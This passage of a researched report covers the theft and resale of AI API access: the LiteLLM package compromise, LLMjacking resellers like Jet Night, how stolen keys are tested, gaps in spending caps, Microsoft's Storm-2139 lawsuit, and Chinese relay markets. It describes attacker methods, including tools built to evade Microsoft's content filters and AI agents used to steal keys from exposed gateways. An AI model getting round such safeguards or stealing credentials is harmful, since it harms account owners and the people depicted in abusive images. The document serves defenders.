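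The second version ran its malicious code whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. The code gathered cloud credentials, database passwords and files where developers keep API keys. It then encrypted them and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's. A firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked the transfer.

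A flaw in the malware led to its discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a Cursor plugin that depended on LiteLLM installed it on an engineer's computer. The malware kept launching copies of itself until the computer crashed, and the engineer investigated. If the attacker had been more careful, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

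The accounts differ on how long the packages were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) cites an outside count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI reports more than 119,000 in two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best, because it hosted the packages and published its own timeline. Many downloads come from automated systems that install the same package repeatedly, so there were far fewer victims than downloads. Fortune (2026) reported that one victim, Mercor, a $10 billion company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, confirmed a breach linked to the attack.

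PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal credentials from developers' machines, use them to poison more packages and then steal from the people who install those. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, according to Datadog Security Labs.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because it specified the exact version of each package to install, a practice called pinning. PyPI recommends lock files, which also record a fingerprint of each package so that the computer can reject an altered copy. It also suggests a cooldown, such as refusing any package less than three days old. PyPI blocked the malicious versions within three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have kept them out.

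Waiting to update has its own risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) describes a flaw in how LiteLLM's gateway checked keys, present from version 1.81.16 until it was fixed in 1.83.7. The gateway copied whatever the caller sent as a key into a database command, so a stranger could send part of a command instead and read the stored credentials. Attackers were trying this within about 36 hours of its public disclosure, ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports, so a three-day wait would have been too long. Users who had followed LiteLLM's advice in March and pinned version 1.82.6 were exposed too. PyPI's answer is to let urgent security fixes bypass the cooldown, which means someone has to keep track of them.

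Some gateways were easy to break into. In February 2026 the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable over the internet. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that 294 accepted the example administrator key, sk-1234, and that 191 of those required no key at all. Attackers have since used AI agents to look for exposed gateways and steal their keys. Amazon observed this on its decoy servers, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*.

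For a small customer with one app and one provider, a gateway may add more risk than it removes. A secrets manager with a separate, capped key is simpler. An organisation with dozens of researchers has more to gain from a gateway, because it can't expect all of them to look after provider keys well. It then has to protect the gateway as carefully as the most valuable key inside it, starting by setting a new administrator key and blocking access from the open internet.

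## Jet Night and the resale of stolen access

Many thieves steal AI access to sell it. Security researchers call the use of someone else's paid access LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), which read and write text. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) described a service called Jet Night, which sold "unlimited" use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google believes that Jet Night ran on stolen keys. One company faced nearly $1 million in charges for requests made through Jet Night.

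The group wrote the report with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which had investigated several such thefts that year. Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). In 2024 the security company Sysdig, which coined the term LLMjacking, estimated that a thief could cost a victim $46,000 a day. The two figures don't establish a trend, because Sysdig calculated what a thief could spend and Google picked some of the worst cases it had seen. As Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, Google didn't publish the number of victims or their total losses, so nobody can work out a typical bill from its report.

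Criminals now sell stolen access more openly. *LLMjacking* (Morin, Sysdig, 2026) describes a marketplace called silver.inc that advertised on Telegram and Discord and took PayPal and cryptocurrency. Pillar Security traced its supply chain and found that bots searched the internet for AI servers that owners had left open, a second system tested those servers, and the marketplace resold access to models from more than 30 providers.

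### From thief to subscriber

Google calls resellers like Jet Night "LLM Mixers". Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the name transfer stations. A transfer station forwards its customers' requests to a provider through a pool of accounts, without the provider's permission. When the accounts belong to victims of theft, the trade works like this:

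1. A thief steals an AI key, or a cloud credential that can create one.
2. The thief sends a tiny request to check that the key works and which models it opens.
3. The operator of a transfer station adds the key to the pool.
4. A subscriber pays the operator and enters the station's address in a coding tool, in place of the provider's.
5. For each request, the station's software picks a working key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The provider bills the key's owner.

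Unit 42 found that many stations run on a few free, open-source programs, such as new-api, which replace failing keys and track what each subscriber owes.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google noticed a "division of labor" between the people who break in and those who resell the access. In one investigation, Google saw two groups working together. Thieves can sell keys to a station instead of finding subscribers themselves, and the station's operator can resell access without knowing how to break into a company. Subscribers only need to know how to change a setting, and some may not realise that the access is stolen.

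The thieves in Google's cases most often started with cloud credentials. These can be worth more than an AI key, because the thief may be able to create more keys and switch on new services. David (2026) notes in *LLMjacking* that in several cases the victim had never used the AI service. The thief used the company's cloud account to turn on Google's Gemini API or Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. So a company that buys no AI can still get a large AI bill, and it is unlikely to have set a limit on a service it doesn't use.

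One group, which Google labels UNC6993, found a badly configured key for a cloud service account and ran up more than $100,000 in charges. It also built a fake sign-up page for a supposed community of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service and told them to copy a block of data from it into a form. The data contained the credential that kept the visitor logged in, so the group could take over the session without a password or phone code. Other attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, the gateway poisoned in March, to turn a limited gateway key into an administrator's key.

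Unit 42 warns that subscribers also take risks, because a station may send their requests to a weaker model than the one they paid for or search their conversations for confidential data. One operator in Google's report offered several companies' models under a single invented brand, D1337-KAIROS, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

### The price of an unlimited plan

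At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, $60 buys 15 million input tokens or 3 million output tokens. A programmer who runs coding agents all day can use that up quickly, so a reseller that paid list price would lose money on its heaviest users. A reseller with stolen keys pays nothing for extra use and can afford to sell the plan as unlimited.

The price alone doesn't prove theft. Duggan puts comparable legitimate plans at $100 to $250 a month. A reseller could undercut them by sharing one plan among several people, which would break the provider's terms but wouldn't require a stolen key. The charges on the victim's account are better evidence. Jet Night also posted outage notices on its Telegram channel, which would fit a service whose keys keep getting cancelled, although honest services have outages too.

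The victim's loss can be far larger than the reseller's income. Jet Night would have needed almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. It had little reason to use a key sparingly, since the owner might cancel it at any moment, and every cancelled key had to be replaced with another. That constant need for new keys helps explain how quickly thieves act. In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers found exposed credentials and added them to a transfer station within minutes. The owners faced nearly a million dollars in charges before they found and stopped the theft. (Neither Unit 42 nor Google names its victims, so their million-dollar cases could overlap.)

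How quickly the Jet Night charges built up is less certain. Google reported more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and nearly $1 million in costs, but *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) gives the two figures separately, and the charges may have built up over a longer period. If they all fell within those eight hours, each request cost about $2 on average. On Opus 5.5, that pays for half a million input tokens, or roughly 375,000 words. A coding agent working on a large program can send that much in one request, but it would be a high average.

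Unit 42's figures suggest a much lower average cost per request. Unit 42 estimates that transfer stations can make tens of millions of requests a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or less than ten cents a request. At ten cents, 500,000 requests would cost $50,000. A million dollars in eight hours is therefore best treated as a worst case, which makes it useful for testing spending limits.

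### Signs that someone is testing a key

Thieves often test a stolen key for days before they use it heavily. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), who work at the security company Wiz, reconstruct one such case in detail by following a stolen Amazon key. The thief took the key in one of the breaches reported in October 2026 by at least nine companies that host software or AI tools for developers, including Fireworks and OpenCode.

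Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone sent a single request with the key, as part of a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organisations. It asked for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then for Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days the key received few requests, presumably to check that it was still valid. On the fourth day someone tried it on a long list of models. A few hours later a script looked up the account's limits, and heavy use began 22 seconds after that. The thief sent about 800,000 requests over the next 30 hours, until someone disabled the key. Roughly 90% of them succeeded.

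Amazon's rate limits blocked only about 6% of the requests, because the key's permissions allowed the thief to spread them across data centres around the world. In one of Google's cases, a thief got around rate limits by creating service accounts, using each one briefly and then deleting it. The same thief watched the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing.

The owner of the Amazon key had about four days to notice the tests, but a spending alert would not have helped. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, explains that thieves set the maximum length of the answer to one token. On Opus 5.5, that token costs two thousandths of a cent. Owners have to look at the request logs for signs such as these:

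- a request from an unfamiliar internet address, especially a home connection
- a request for a model that the company doesn't use, or for many models in quick succession
- one-token requests sent to several regions
- an AI service that someone has switched on without approval, which Google advises companies to treat as a critical security incident

*Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes a typical sequence on Amazon's cloud. The thief's program looks up whose credential it has, lists the available models and then tries several of Anthropic's. Newer tools use a different Amazon command to try the models, so an owner who watches for only one of the two commands can miss the test.

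Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. Programmers send one-token requests to check that a service is running. Duggan suggests looking for requests with the "temperature" set to zero, which makes answers more predictable, but many ordinary programs use that setting too. A combination of signs is much stronger evidence that a key has been stolen. For example, if one app has used a key from one server for a year, there is no good reason for someone to test eight models with it from a home connection.

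### What a late cap lets through

If nobody notices the tests, a spend cap can still limit the loss, but providers don't enforce caps instantly. The most a thief can spend is

what is left under the cap + (spending per minute × delay in minutes).

Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, state that Google's project spending caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes and that customers pay for any usage in the meantime. In the worst case for Jet Night's victim, the thief spent $1 million in eight hours, or about $2,083 a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would add about $20,800 to the bill, however low the customer had set the cap.

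Google also sets a monthly cap for each usage tier, listed in *Billing*. The table shows how long each cap would last at $2,083 a minute and how much the thief could spend in total if these caps also take effect ten minutes late.

| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap | Time to reach it | Total with a ten-minute delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Links a billing account | $250 | 7 seconds | About $21,100 |
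| 2 | Has paid $100, and 3 days have passed since the first payment | $2,000 | 58 seconds | About $22,800 |
| 3, lowest cap | Has paid $1,000, and 30 days have passed since the first payment | $20,000 | 10 minutes | About $40,800 |
| 3, higher cap | Same as above | $100,000 | 48 minutes | About $120,800 |

Even the largest of these totals is far below $1 million. The totals for the lower tiers are also too high, because rate limits would stop a new account from spending so fast. A rate limit is a poor substitute for a budget, but it greatly reduces how much an account can overspend when its cap takes effect late. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows at most about $16 a minute on Opus 5.5, so a ten-minute delay would cost only about $160.

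The companies with the most to lose may not get these caps. Google doesn't offer them on accounts it bills by invoice, as it does for many large businesses. Customers can set a separate cap in Google's cloud console, but each one covers only one service in one project, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. Duggan mentions attackers who attached their own projects to victims' billing accounts, and a cap on the victim's project would not have limited spending in the attackers' projects. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can also remove the caps and switch off the alerts, according to Unit 42.

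Other providers' limits have similar gaps. OpenAI's hard limit can let some spending go over it, and Anthropic's lowest monthly cap of $500 would last 14 seconds at the worst-case rate if rate limits allowed it. Amazon's long-standing budget tool can withdraw access when costs pass a set amount, but it relies on billing data that is updated only a few times a day. At the worst-case rate, an attacker could spend the whole million dollars during an eight-hour wait for new data.

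### Caps that rise by themselves

Google automatically moves customers to higher tiers, which have higher spending caps. Payments for any of its cloud products count toward a higher tier, so a company that has paid for storage for years could qualify for a cap of $20,000 or more while using almost no AI. The cap reflects how much Google trusts the customer to pay, which may be far more than the customer meant to spend.

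A theft might raise the cap. On postpaid accounts, Google charges the card when costs reach a set threshold. That payment counts toward the next tier, and upgrades usually take effect within ten minutes. If the account is old enough, the first $250 of a thief's usage could bring it to tier 2, and the next $2,000 to tier 3.

This may be what happened to Jesse Davies, who had built more than 120 apps with Google's tools. Index.vn reported that in April 2026 Davies had a budget alert set at A$10 and woke up to a bill for A$25,672.86. Tom's Hardware put the bill at US$18,000 and reported that the attacker had also exceeded a US$1,400 spending cap. The attacker sent about 60,000 requests, at an average of 30 US cents each. If a ten-minute delay explained the extra US$16,600, about 55,000 of those requests would have had to arrive in ten minutes, or more than 90 a second. An automatic upgrade is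 more likely, and a bill of US$18,000 would fit under tier 3's lowest cap.

Customers can protect themselves by setting their own project cap, which doesn't rise with the tier. Google could help by asking customers for approval before it raises a tier's cap, at least when spending has just jumped. This would be less convenient for growing businesses than automatic upgrades, but approval would take only a minute.

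Prepaid credit is a simpler limit. Google now puts new Gemini customers on a prepaid plan by default, with a minimum purchase of $10 and a maximum of $5,000. When the balance reaches zero, all the account's keys stop working. The balance can fall slightly below zero because of delays, and Google deducts the difference from the next purchase.

But Google also recommends automatic reloading, to avoid interruptions. In its example, Google charges the customer's card for another $100 of credit whenever the balance drops below $30. A thief spending $16 a minute would trigger a charge about every six minutes. Customers who turn on reloading should also set the monthly limit Google offers on these charges.

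### The case against hard caps

A cap can shut down a working product. When an account reaches its tier cap, Google pauses the Gemini API for every project on the account until the first of the next month, unless it agrees to raise the cap.

After a customer lifts a cap in Google's cloud console, the service can take up to an hour to recover fully. The cap stays off for the rest of the month unless the customer raises the amount. An owner who lifts it before replacing the stolen key has no protection when the thief comes back.

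These are good reasons to set caps carefully, but they rarely justify having none. A developer who normally spends $180 a month could set a cap of $500, which they would reach only if use nearly tripled. The cap would prevent a bill like the $82,314 one that followed the theft of a Gemini key.

The decision is harder for a company with large and irregular bills. A business that spends $30,000 a month might set its cap at $45,000 to allow for busy periods, and at the worst-case rate a thief could use all of that in 22 minutes on the first day of the month. A daily cap of $3,000 would suit this business much better, because it would allow three times the average day's spending and still stop a thief early. Google offers only monthly caps. Until providers offer shorter periods, companies can put each product in its own project with its own cap, so that a theft in one doesn't shut down the others.

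### Who pays for the theft

The customer usually has to pay under both Google's and Anthropic's terms. Unit 42 found that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money and that a bill can bankrupt a small business.

The owner of the account with the $82,314 bill feared that. Tom's Hardware reported that Google's representative at first cited the company's "shared responsibility model", under which Google secures its cloud and customers secure their own accounts, and indicated that the charges would probably stand. In a forum post titled *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, another customer had to ask for relief from $1,900 in charges even though Google had already suspended the customer's project because its activity looked like hijacking. Such posts probably make providers look stricter than they are, since customers who get a quick refund have less reason to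 complain in public.

US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to catch fraud early. AI providers have a weaker incentive because they can bill a customer for a thief's use of their account. They could also afford to forgive some of these charges, since running a model normally costs them less than the list price.

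If providers refunded every theft in full, customers would have less reason to protect their keys, and a dishonest customer could run an expensive job and then report a theft. A fairer rule would have the customer pay up to the cap they chose and the provider absorb anything beyond it, since only the provider can shorten the delay. Google's current terms make the customer pay the charges above the cap, and the customer's only protection is to set the cap lower than they need.

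## Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure keys

In December 2024, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure, sued a group over stolen Azure keys. It accused the group of stealing the keys from paying customers and selling access to people who made harmful images. Microsoft said the case was its first against people who create harmful content with AI. Customers who lose money to a key thief rarely have the means to sue the thief themselves.

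### The stolen keys and the relay

In July 2024, Microsoft staff found that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities with an AI image generator. They revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft eventually replaced 379 keys and notified their owners, according to slides on the website of NCSL, an association of US state legislatures.

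In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company's lawyers conceded that they didn't know exactly how the group had obtained every key. Steven Masada, another Microsoft lawyer, gives a simpler account in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, writing that the group copied keys from public websites where customers had exposed them.

The group built two programs to use the keys. One, called de3u, gave users a simple form for describing the picture they wanted from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The other ran on a relay server, which forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key and returned the picture. The tools also helped users evade Microsoft's safeguards.

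Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group's members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and sold access; and users, who made thousands of images. Many of the images were sexually explicit, violent or hateful, and some were sexual images of real people who hadn't consented.

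Microsoft limited Azure's OpenAI service to customers who met its eligibility criteria, but a thief with a stolen key could skip the screening because the key's owner had already passed it. Keys were also the default way to log in to most Azure services, although Microsoft advised customers to use its identity system for serious work. As with Google's map keys, customers who kept the default had less protection than the provider recommended.

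### Why a contract claim wouldn't work

The pictures broke Microsoft's code of conduct for AI, but Microsoft didn't allege that the defendants had agreed to it. Microsoft's contracts were with the customers whose keys were stolen, so a claim based only on those contracts would have been stronger against the customers than against the defendants.

In 2026 Microsoft sued a group that had opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts to get certificates that made malware look trustworthy. The suit included a claim for breach of contract, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime*. Unlike key thieves, these defendants had accepted Microsoft's terms when they opened the accounts.

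Against Storm-2139, Microsoft therefore relied on laws that protect a company from strangers. It made seven claims.

### Computer fraud

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, Microsoft had to show that the defendants intentionally entered its computers without authorisation, caused damage and cost it at least $5,000 within a year. Microsoft could easily show the financial loss because its staff and lawyers had spent months investigating.

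In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate in exchange for money did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By similar reasoning, Microsoft would struggle to use the law against a paying customer who made forbidden images with their own key. Someone with a stolen key had no permission to use the service at all, so Microsoft could also sue three users who, as far as it knew, had made no forbidden images.

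### Copyright circumvention

Two claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around a digital lock on a copyrighted work. The work here was Microsoft's own software for routing requests and filtering harmful content, not the pictures or the AI model, and the lock was the system that checks keys. Violating a content rule doesn't by itself count as getting around a lock, so Microsoft had to show that the defendants had done so.

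It isn't clear that using a valid key counts as circumvention. A federal court in New York held in 2004, in *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, that someone who logs in with another person's valid password hasn't circumvented anything, although a court in California later disagreed. This may be why Microsoft also stressed that the defendants had manipulated their requests and evaded its filters.

The second copyright claim covers people who supply tools designed mainly for circumvention, so it can apply to a toolmaker who never used Azure. Microsoft brought only this claim and the racketeering claim against a defendant in Hong Kong, who had adapted the relay software for Google's cloud and apparently held stolen Google keys.

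The law also allows fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation, so the owner doesn't have to prove its actual loss. Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 violations under each claim, so each claim could be worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

### Trademark

Azure attaches a hidden label to the pictures it makes, naming Microsoft as their source. Under the Lanham Act, the US trademark law, Microsoft had to show that people who saw the label were likely to think Microsoft had sponsored or approved the pictures. It also argued that the pictures would tarnish its famous brand. The Lanham Act claim depended on the group distributing the pictures, because a user who breaks Microsoft's terms in private doesn't mislead anyone about the brand.

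This looks like the weakest of the seven claims. Microsoft's own system added the label, which was accurate because Microsoft's service had made the picture. But Microsoft has won uncontested trademark claims before. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, available on Justia, the defendants didn't respond, so the court entered a default judgment, finding that the operators of a network of hijacked computers had misused Microsoft's trademarks.

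### Racketeering

Congress wrote the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, to fight organised crime. Microsoft had to show that the defendants ran a joint enterprise through a pattern of crimes listed in the law, and that this harmed its business or property. Microsoft alleged two of the listed crimes, wire fraud and fraud with "access devices", a category that includes stolen card numbers and account codes. The list does not include breach of terms.

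A company that wins under RICO gets three times its damages plus its legal fees. It can also treat toolmakers, resellers and users as parts of one operation. But RICO requires a "pattern" of crime, and the Supreme Court has held that a few weeks or months of crime don't count unless they threaten to continue. Most of the conduct Microsoft described took place in less than eight weeks, between 26 July and 17 September 2024. Microsoft argued that the group would start again once it had new keys, and that the group was attacking other AI providers too.

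### Trespass and interference with contracts

Microsoft brought its last two claims under Virginia law. One of them, trespass to chattels, covers the unauthorized use of movable property, including computers. The owner must show that the use was intentional and caused some harm, so showing that someone broke a rule isn't enough. Microsoft said it was harmed by the burden on its machines, the time and money it had spent, and the damage to its reputation with customers.

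The claim for tortious interference comes closest to contract law. It lets a company sue an outsider who knows about a contract and deliberately disrupts it. The contracts were Microsoft's agreements with the customers whose keys were stolen, and the group disrupted them by using up credit those customers had paid for. Microsoft had to show that this harmed its dealings with the customers and caused it a loss. The claim did not depend on whether the pictures broke Microsoft's code of conduct.

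None of the seven claims is for the harm to the people in the pictures, who would have to rely on other laws, such as those on intimate images. Microsoft shared information about the pictures and the case with the victims it knew of.

### Criminal charges and unwitting subscribers

Hacking, wire fraud and access device fraud are also crimes, but only prosecutors can bring charges. They have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Microsoft only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. The company prepared to refer suspects to the police in the US and abroad. It had identified one suspect in Illinois and another in Florida, and it kept their names secret to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For the same reason, it dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect but kept the right to sue again.

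Microsoft accused the users of knowingly using stolen access. Its case would be harder to prove against a subscriber who believed a service like Jet Night was an honest reseller, because the fraud crimes require an intent to defraud and the hacking claim requires intentional access without authorisation. Trespass may be an exception, because it generally requires only that the person meant to use the computer. A subscriber who found the service on a message board where people traded stolen keys would have a much weaker excuse.

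### Seizing the website

Microsoft filed the complaint on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court kept it sealed until 10 January 2025, which gave the group less chance to move its operation before Microsoft could act. During that time, the judge issued a temporary order that let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

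Virginia suited this request because the organisations that manage all .org and .net web addresses have their headquarters there, so a local judge can order them to hand over an address wherever its owner lives. Microsoft also cited their location to argue that the court had jurisdiction over the foreign defendants, and added that the relay saved pictures on a computer in Virginia.

Microsoft has used such orders against criminal networks for years. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* traces them to the courts' flexible power to issue injunctions. In a notice to the defendants in a 2026 case, Microsoft said it was asking the court to make the organisations that manage the addresses transfer or disable them, and to preserve the websites' contents until the dispute was over. Microsoft can therefore collect evidence as well as shut down a service.

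The risk is that the judge hears only one side. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a judge to let it take over web addresses belonging to No-IP, a company with many innocent users. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* called the collateral damage "immense", and No-IP complained that Microsoft had never asked it to block the offending addresses. Seizing a single website that mainly sold stolen access poses much less risk to innocent users.

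The Storm-2139 seizure produced useful evidence. After the filings became public, members of the group began blaming each other. Some posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, while others sent the lawyers tips. One tip described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but it isn't reliable evidence because the members were trying to shift blame.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It still listed a suspected provider in Austria and seven users as "Does", the name US courts use for unidentified defendants.

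### No judgment so far

Microsoft doesn't appear to have won a judgment or reached a settlement. In mid-2026, Microsoft's case history, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, listed the seizure but no arrests or convictions in this case. For two other cases, it listed arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. On the legal news service Law360, the case page *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* has no news after January 2025. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, but that is temporary and doesn't establish that anyone is liable. Microsoft's accusations against the four named people remain unproven.

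Earlier cases against foreign defendants ended in several ways. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), Microsoft asked the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia for a default judgment and a permanent injunction against a named defendant, and the judge entered the injunction. Microsoft settled with a programmer in St Petersburg (Microsoft, 2012). King & Spalding's *Southern District of New York Issues Terminating Sanctions* describes Google's lawsuit against the Russian operators of another network, who took part in the case but tried to deceive the court. The court ruled against them and ordered them to pay Google's legal costs.

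Even if Microsoft wins, it may struggle to collect money from defendants who have no property in the US. The US also has no extradition treaty with Iran or Vietnam. The defendant in Britain is easier to reach, because the US has a treaty with Britain and Microsoft could sue there directly. Microsoft later brought its first major cybercrime suit outside the US, against a service called RedVDS, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure*.

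### What the suit achieved

Replacing the stolen keys probably did more to protect the Azure customers than the lawsuit did. Microsoft told the court that the group would have kept using those accounts after September 2024 if Microsoft hadn't cancelled the keys. It sued three months later. But Microsoft also alleged that the wider scheme continued until at least January 2025, and the seizure seems to have disrupted what was left.

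The suit also helped Microsoft identify people it had known only by online nicknames, which cancelling keys can't do. Someone named in a federal lawsuit also has more to fear than someone who has to find another key. Microsoft cites the panic in the group's chats as evidence of deterrence, but the company selected those messages itself, and frightened people don't necessarily stop. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the suit "a positive move" but wasn't sure it would matter in the end. The suit didn't deter everyone, since services like Jet Night were still selling stolen access in 2026.

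A seized website is also easy to replace. In cases against government-backed hackers, Microsoft has asked courts to appoint monitors, which lets it seize new addresses soon after they appear. The same arrangement would suit cases against resellers of stolen AI access.

### Why the customers didn't sue

The customers could have sued under some of the same laws. The computer fraud act allows suits by anyone with large enough losses, and RICO allows them by anyone whose business or property the crimes have harmed. But Microsoft owned the software, trademarks and computers, so the customers had no obvious way to bring the copyright, trademark and trespass claims.

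Customers also had much less evidence than Microsoft. A customer could see strange charges on one account, while Microsoft could connect hundreds of stolen keys to the same tools. Microsoft normally stored requests and pictures for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and it has had a department for such cases since 2008. A customer would have had to hire lawyers and investigators to pursue strangers abroad, probably for more than the theft had cost. Some would also have had to explain why their key was on a public website.

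Microsoft told these customers about the thefts and helped them improve their security, but it didn't offer them any compensation in its suit. It asked the court to award it the damages and the group's profits, and it hasn't mentioned refunds in its public statements about the case.

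## Resellers in China and checks on customers' identity

Jet Night's subscribers could have bought the same models legally at a higher price. But Anthropic doesn't serve mainland China, so many customers of Chinese transfer stations can't buy Claude from it. They buy from these resellers instead, often for about a tenth of what Anthropic charges.

Two investigations describe this market. Zilan Qian (2026) of the Oxford China Policy Lab based *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, published in May, on desk research and informal conversations. Matt Lenhard (2026), a software engineer who had dealt with constant abuse at an AI gateway, published *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* in June. Willison notes that Lenhard's main source was a single thread on a Chinese forum. Qian and Lenhard explain convincingly how the trade works, but they have much less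 evidence of where its profits come from.

### How the trade works

A developer in China sets a coding tool to connect to the transfer station's server, which is outside the country, and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The developer doesn't need a foreign credit card or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from.

Legitimate companies such as OpenRouter pass requests on to providers too, but openly and with the providers' agreement, which transfer stations lack. Most stations also skip the registration that Chinese law requires of AI services. Qian found that small stations usually go unpunished for this and that the risk grows with the size of the business.

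Few operators handle every step of the trade. Merchants sell accounts, along with payment cards that pass the provider's sign-up checks. Other businesses combine hundreds of these accounts into a pool and replace any that the provider closes. The transfer stations sell access to the public, answer customers' questions and compete on price. Many operators run both a pool and a station.

The customers include students, professors, programmers, start-ups and smaller resellers. Some want answers to use as training data for their own models. The supply includes some stolen keys. Lenhard found that pools also use products built on AI models, so a company with an unguarded support chatbot on its website may pay when a stranger uses it for programming.

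Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of these relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. They were spread across 457 hosting networks, so no single hosting company could shut down most of them. One operator can run many servers, so the number of businesses is much less certain. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

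### How Claude can cost a tenth of its price

According to Qian, one yuan (about 14 US cents) usually buys tokens that cost a dollar at official prices. Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which is roughly $60, or less than two cents per dollar of credit. (Lenhard's article gives 13 cents, apparently because it treats yuan as dollars.) The ten cheapest relays Lenhard tracks all had median discounts of at least 94%.

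Chinese developers describe the business as "one fish, three meals", because a station can profit from the same customer in three ways.

One way stations keep prices low is to buy access for less than the list price. They collect free trial credit, use discounts meant for companies and universities, and resell allowances that other customers haven't used. They also split subscriptions among several customers. Anthropic's Max plan costs a flat $200 a month, and the same amount of use would cost far more through the API. If a station can get $2,000 worth of use at API prices out of one plan, it can charge a tenth of the API price and break even.

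Team Cymru's scan suggests that shared subscriptions are an important source. Of the first 10,867 relays, 87% ran a free program that can turn subscriptions into API access. But it has other functions, and Team Cymru couldn't see which ones each operator used. Accounts paid for with stolen cards cost a station almost nothing, but Qian couldn't establish how common they are.

Another way to profit is to give customers less than they paid for. A customer who selects Anthropic's best model can't see whether the station sends the request to a cheaper one. The station can also make the customer use more tokens. When a station moves a conversation to a different account, the customer loses the discount for cached text and pays full price for the whole conversation again. Stations switch accounts to avoid bans, so the extra charge may be a side effect rather than deliberate.

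The third source of profit is the customers' own requests and answers, which a station could record and sell.

### The unproven trade in logs

Every request and answer passes through the station's server, where the operator can copy it. The logs of a coding agent can contain a company's source code, the steps the model took and the engineers' corrections, all of which would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers have claimed that stations make their real profit by selling these logs and that cheap access is just a way to attract customers.

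Qian writes that it "remains unverified" whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or who would buy them. Some collections of Claude's reasoning are available online with no clear source, but anyone with an account could have made them. Lenhard quotes a forum user who described a multi-billion-yuan industry in training Chinese models on Claude's answers but wouldn't name any company involved. Qian writes later in the same article that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

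Qian also argues that stations need to sell logs to offer discounts of 90% or 95%, but a station with stolen cards or heavily shared subscriptions could offer the same discounts without selling logs.

Network traffic doesn't settle the matter either. Team Cymru watched 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and receive only 1.4 back. Its researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the requests. Ordinary coding agents could produce the same imbalance, since they often resend much of a program and conversation at each step and get back a few lines. Someone collecting training data would probably want longer answers.

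A customer should still assume that the operator can read everything. That is reason enough for a company not to send its source code through an anonymous operator's server, even without proof that a market for logs exists.

### Testing whether resellers deliver the right model

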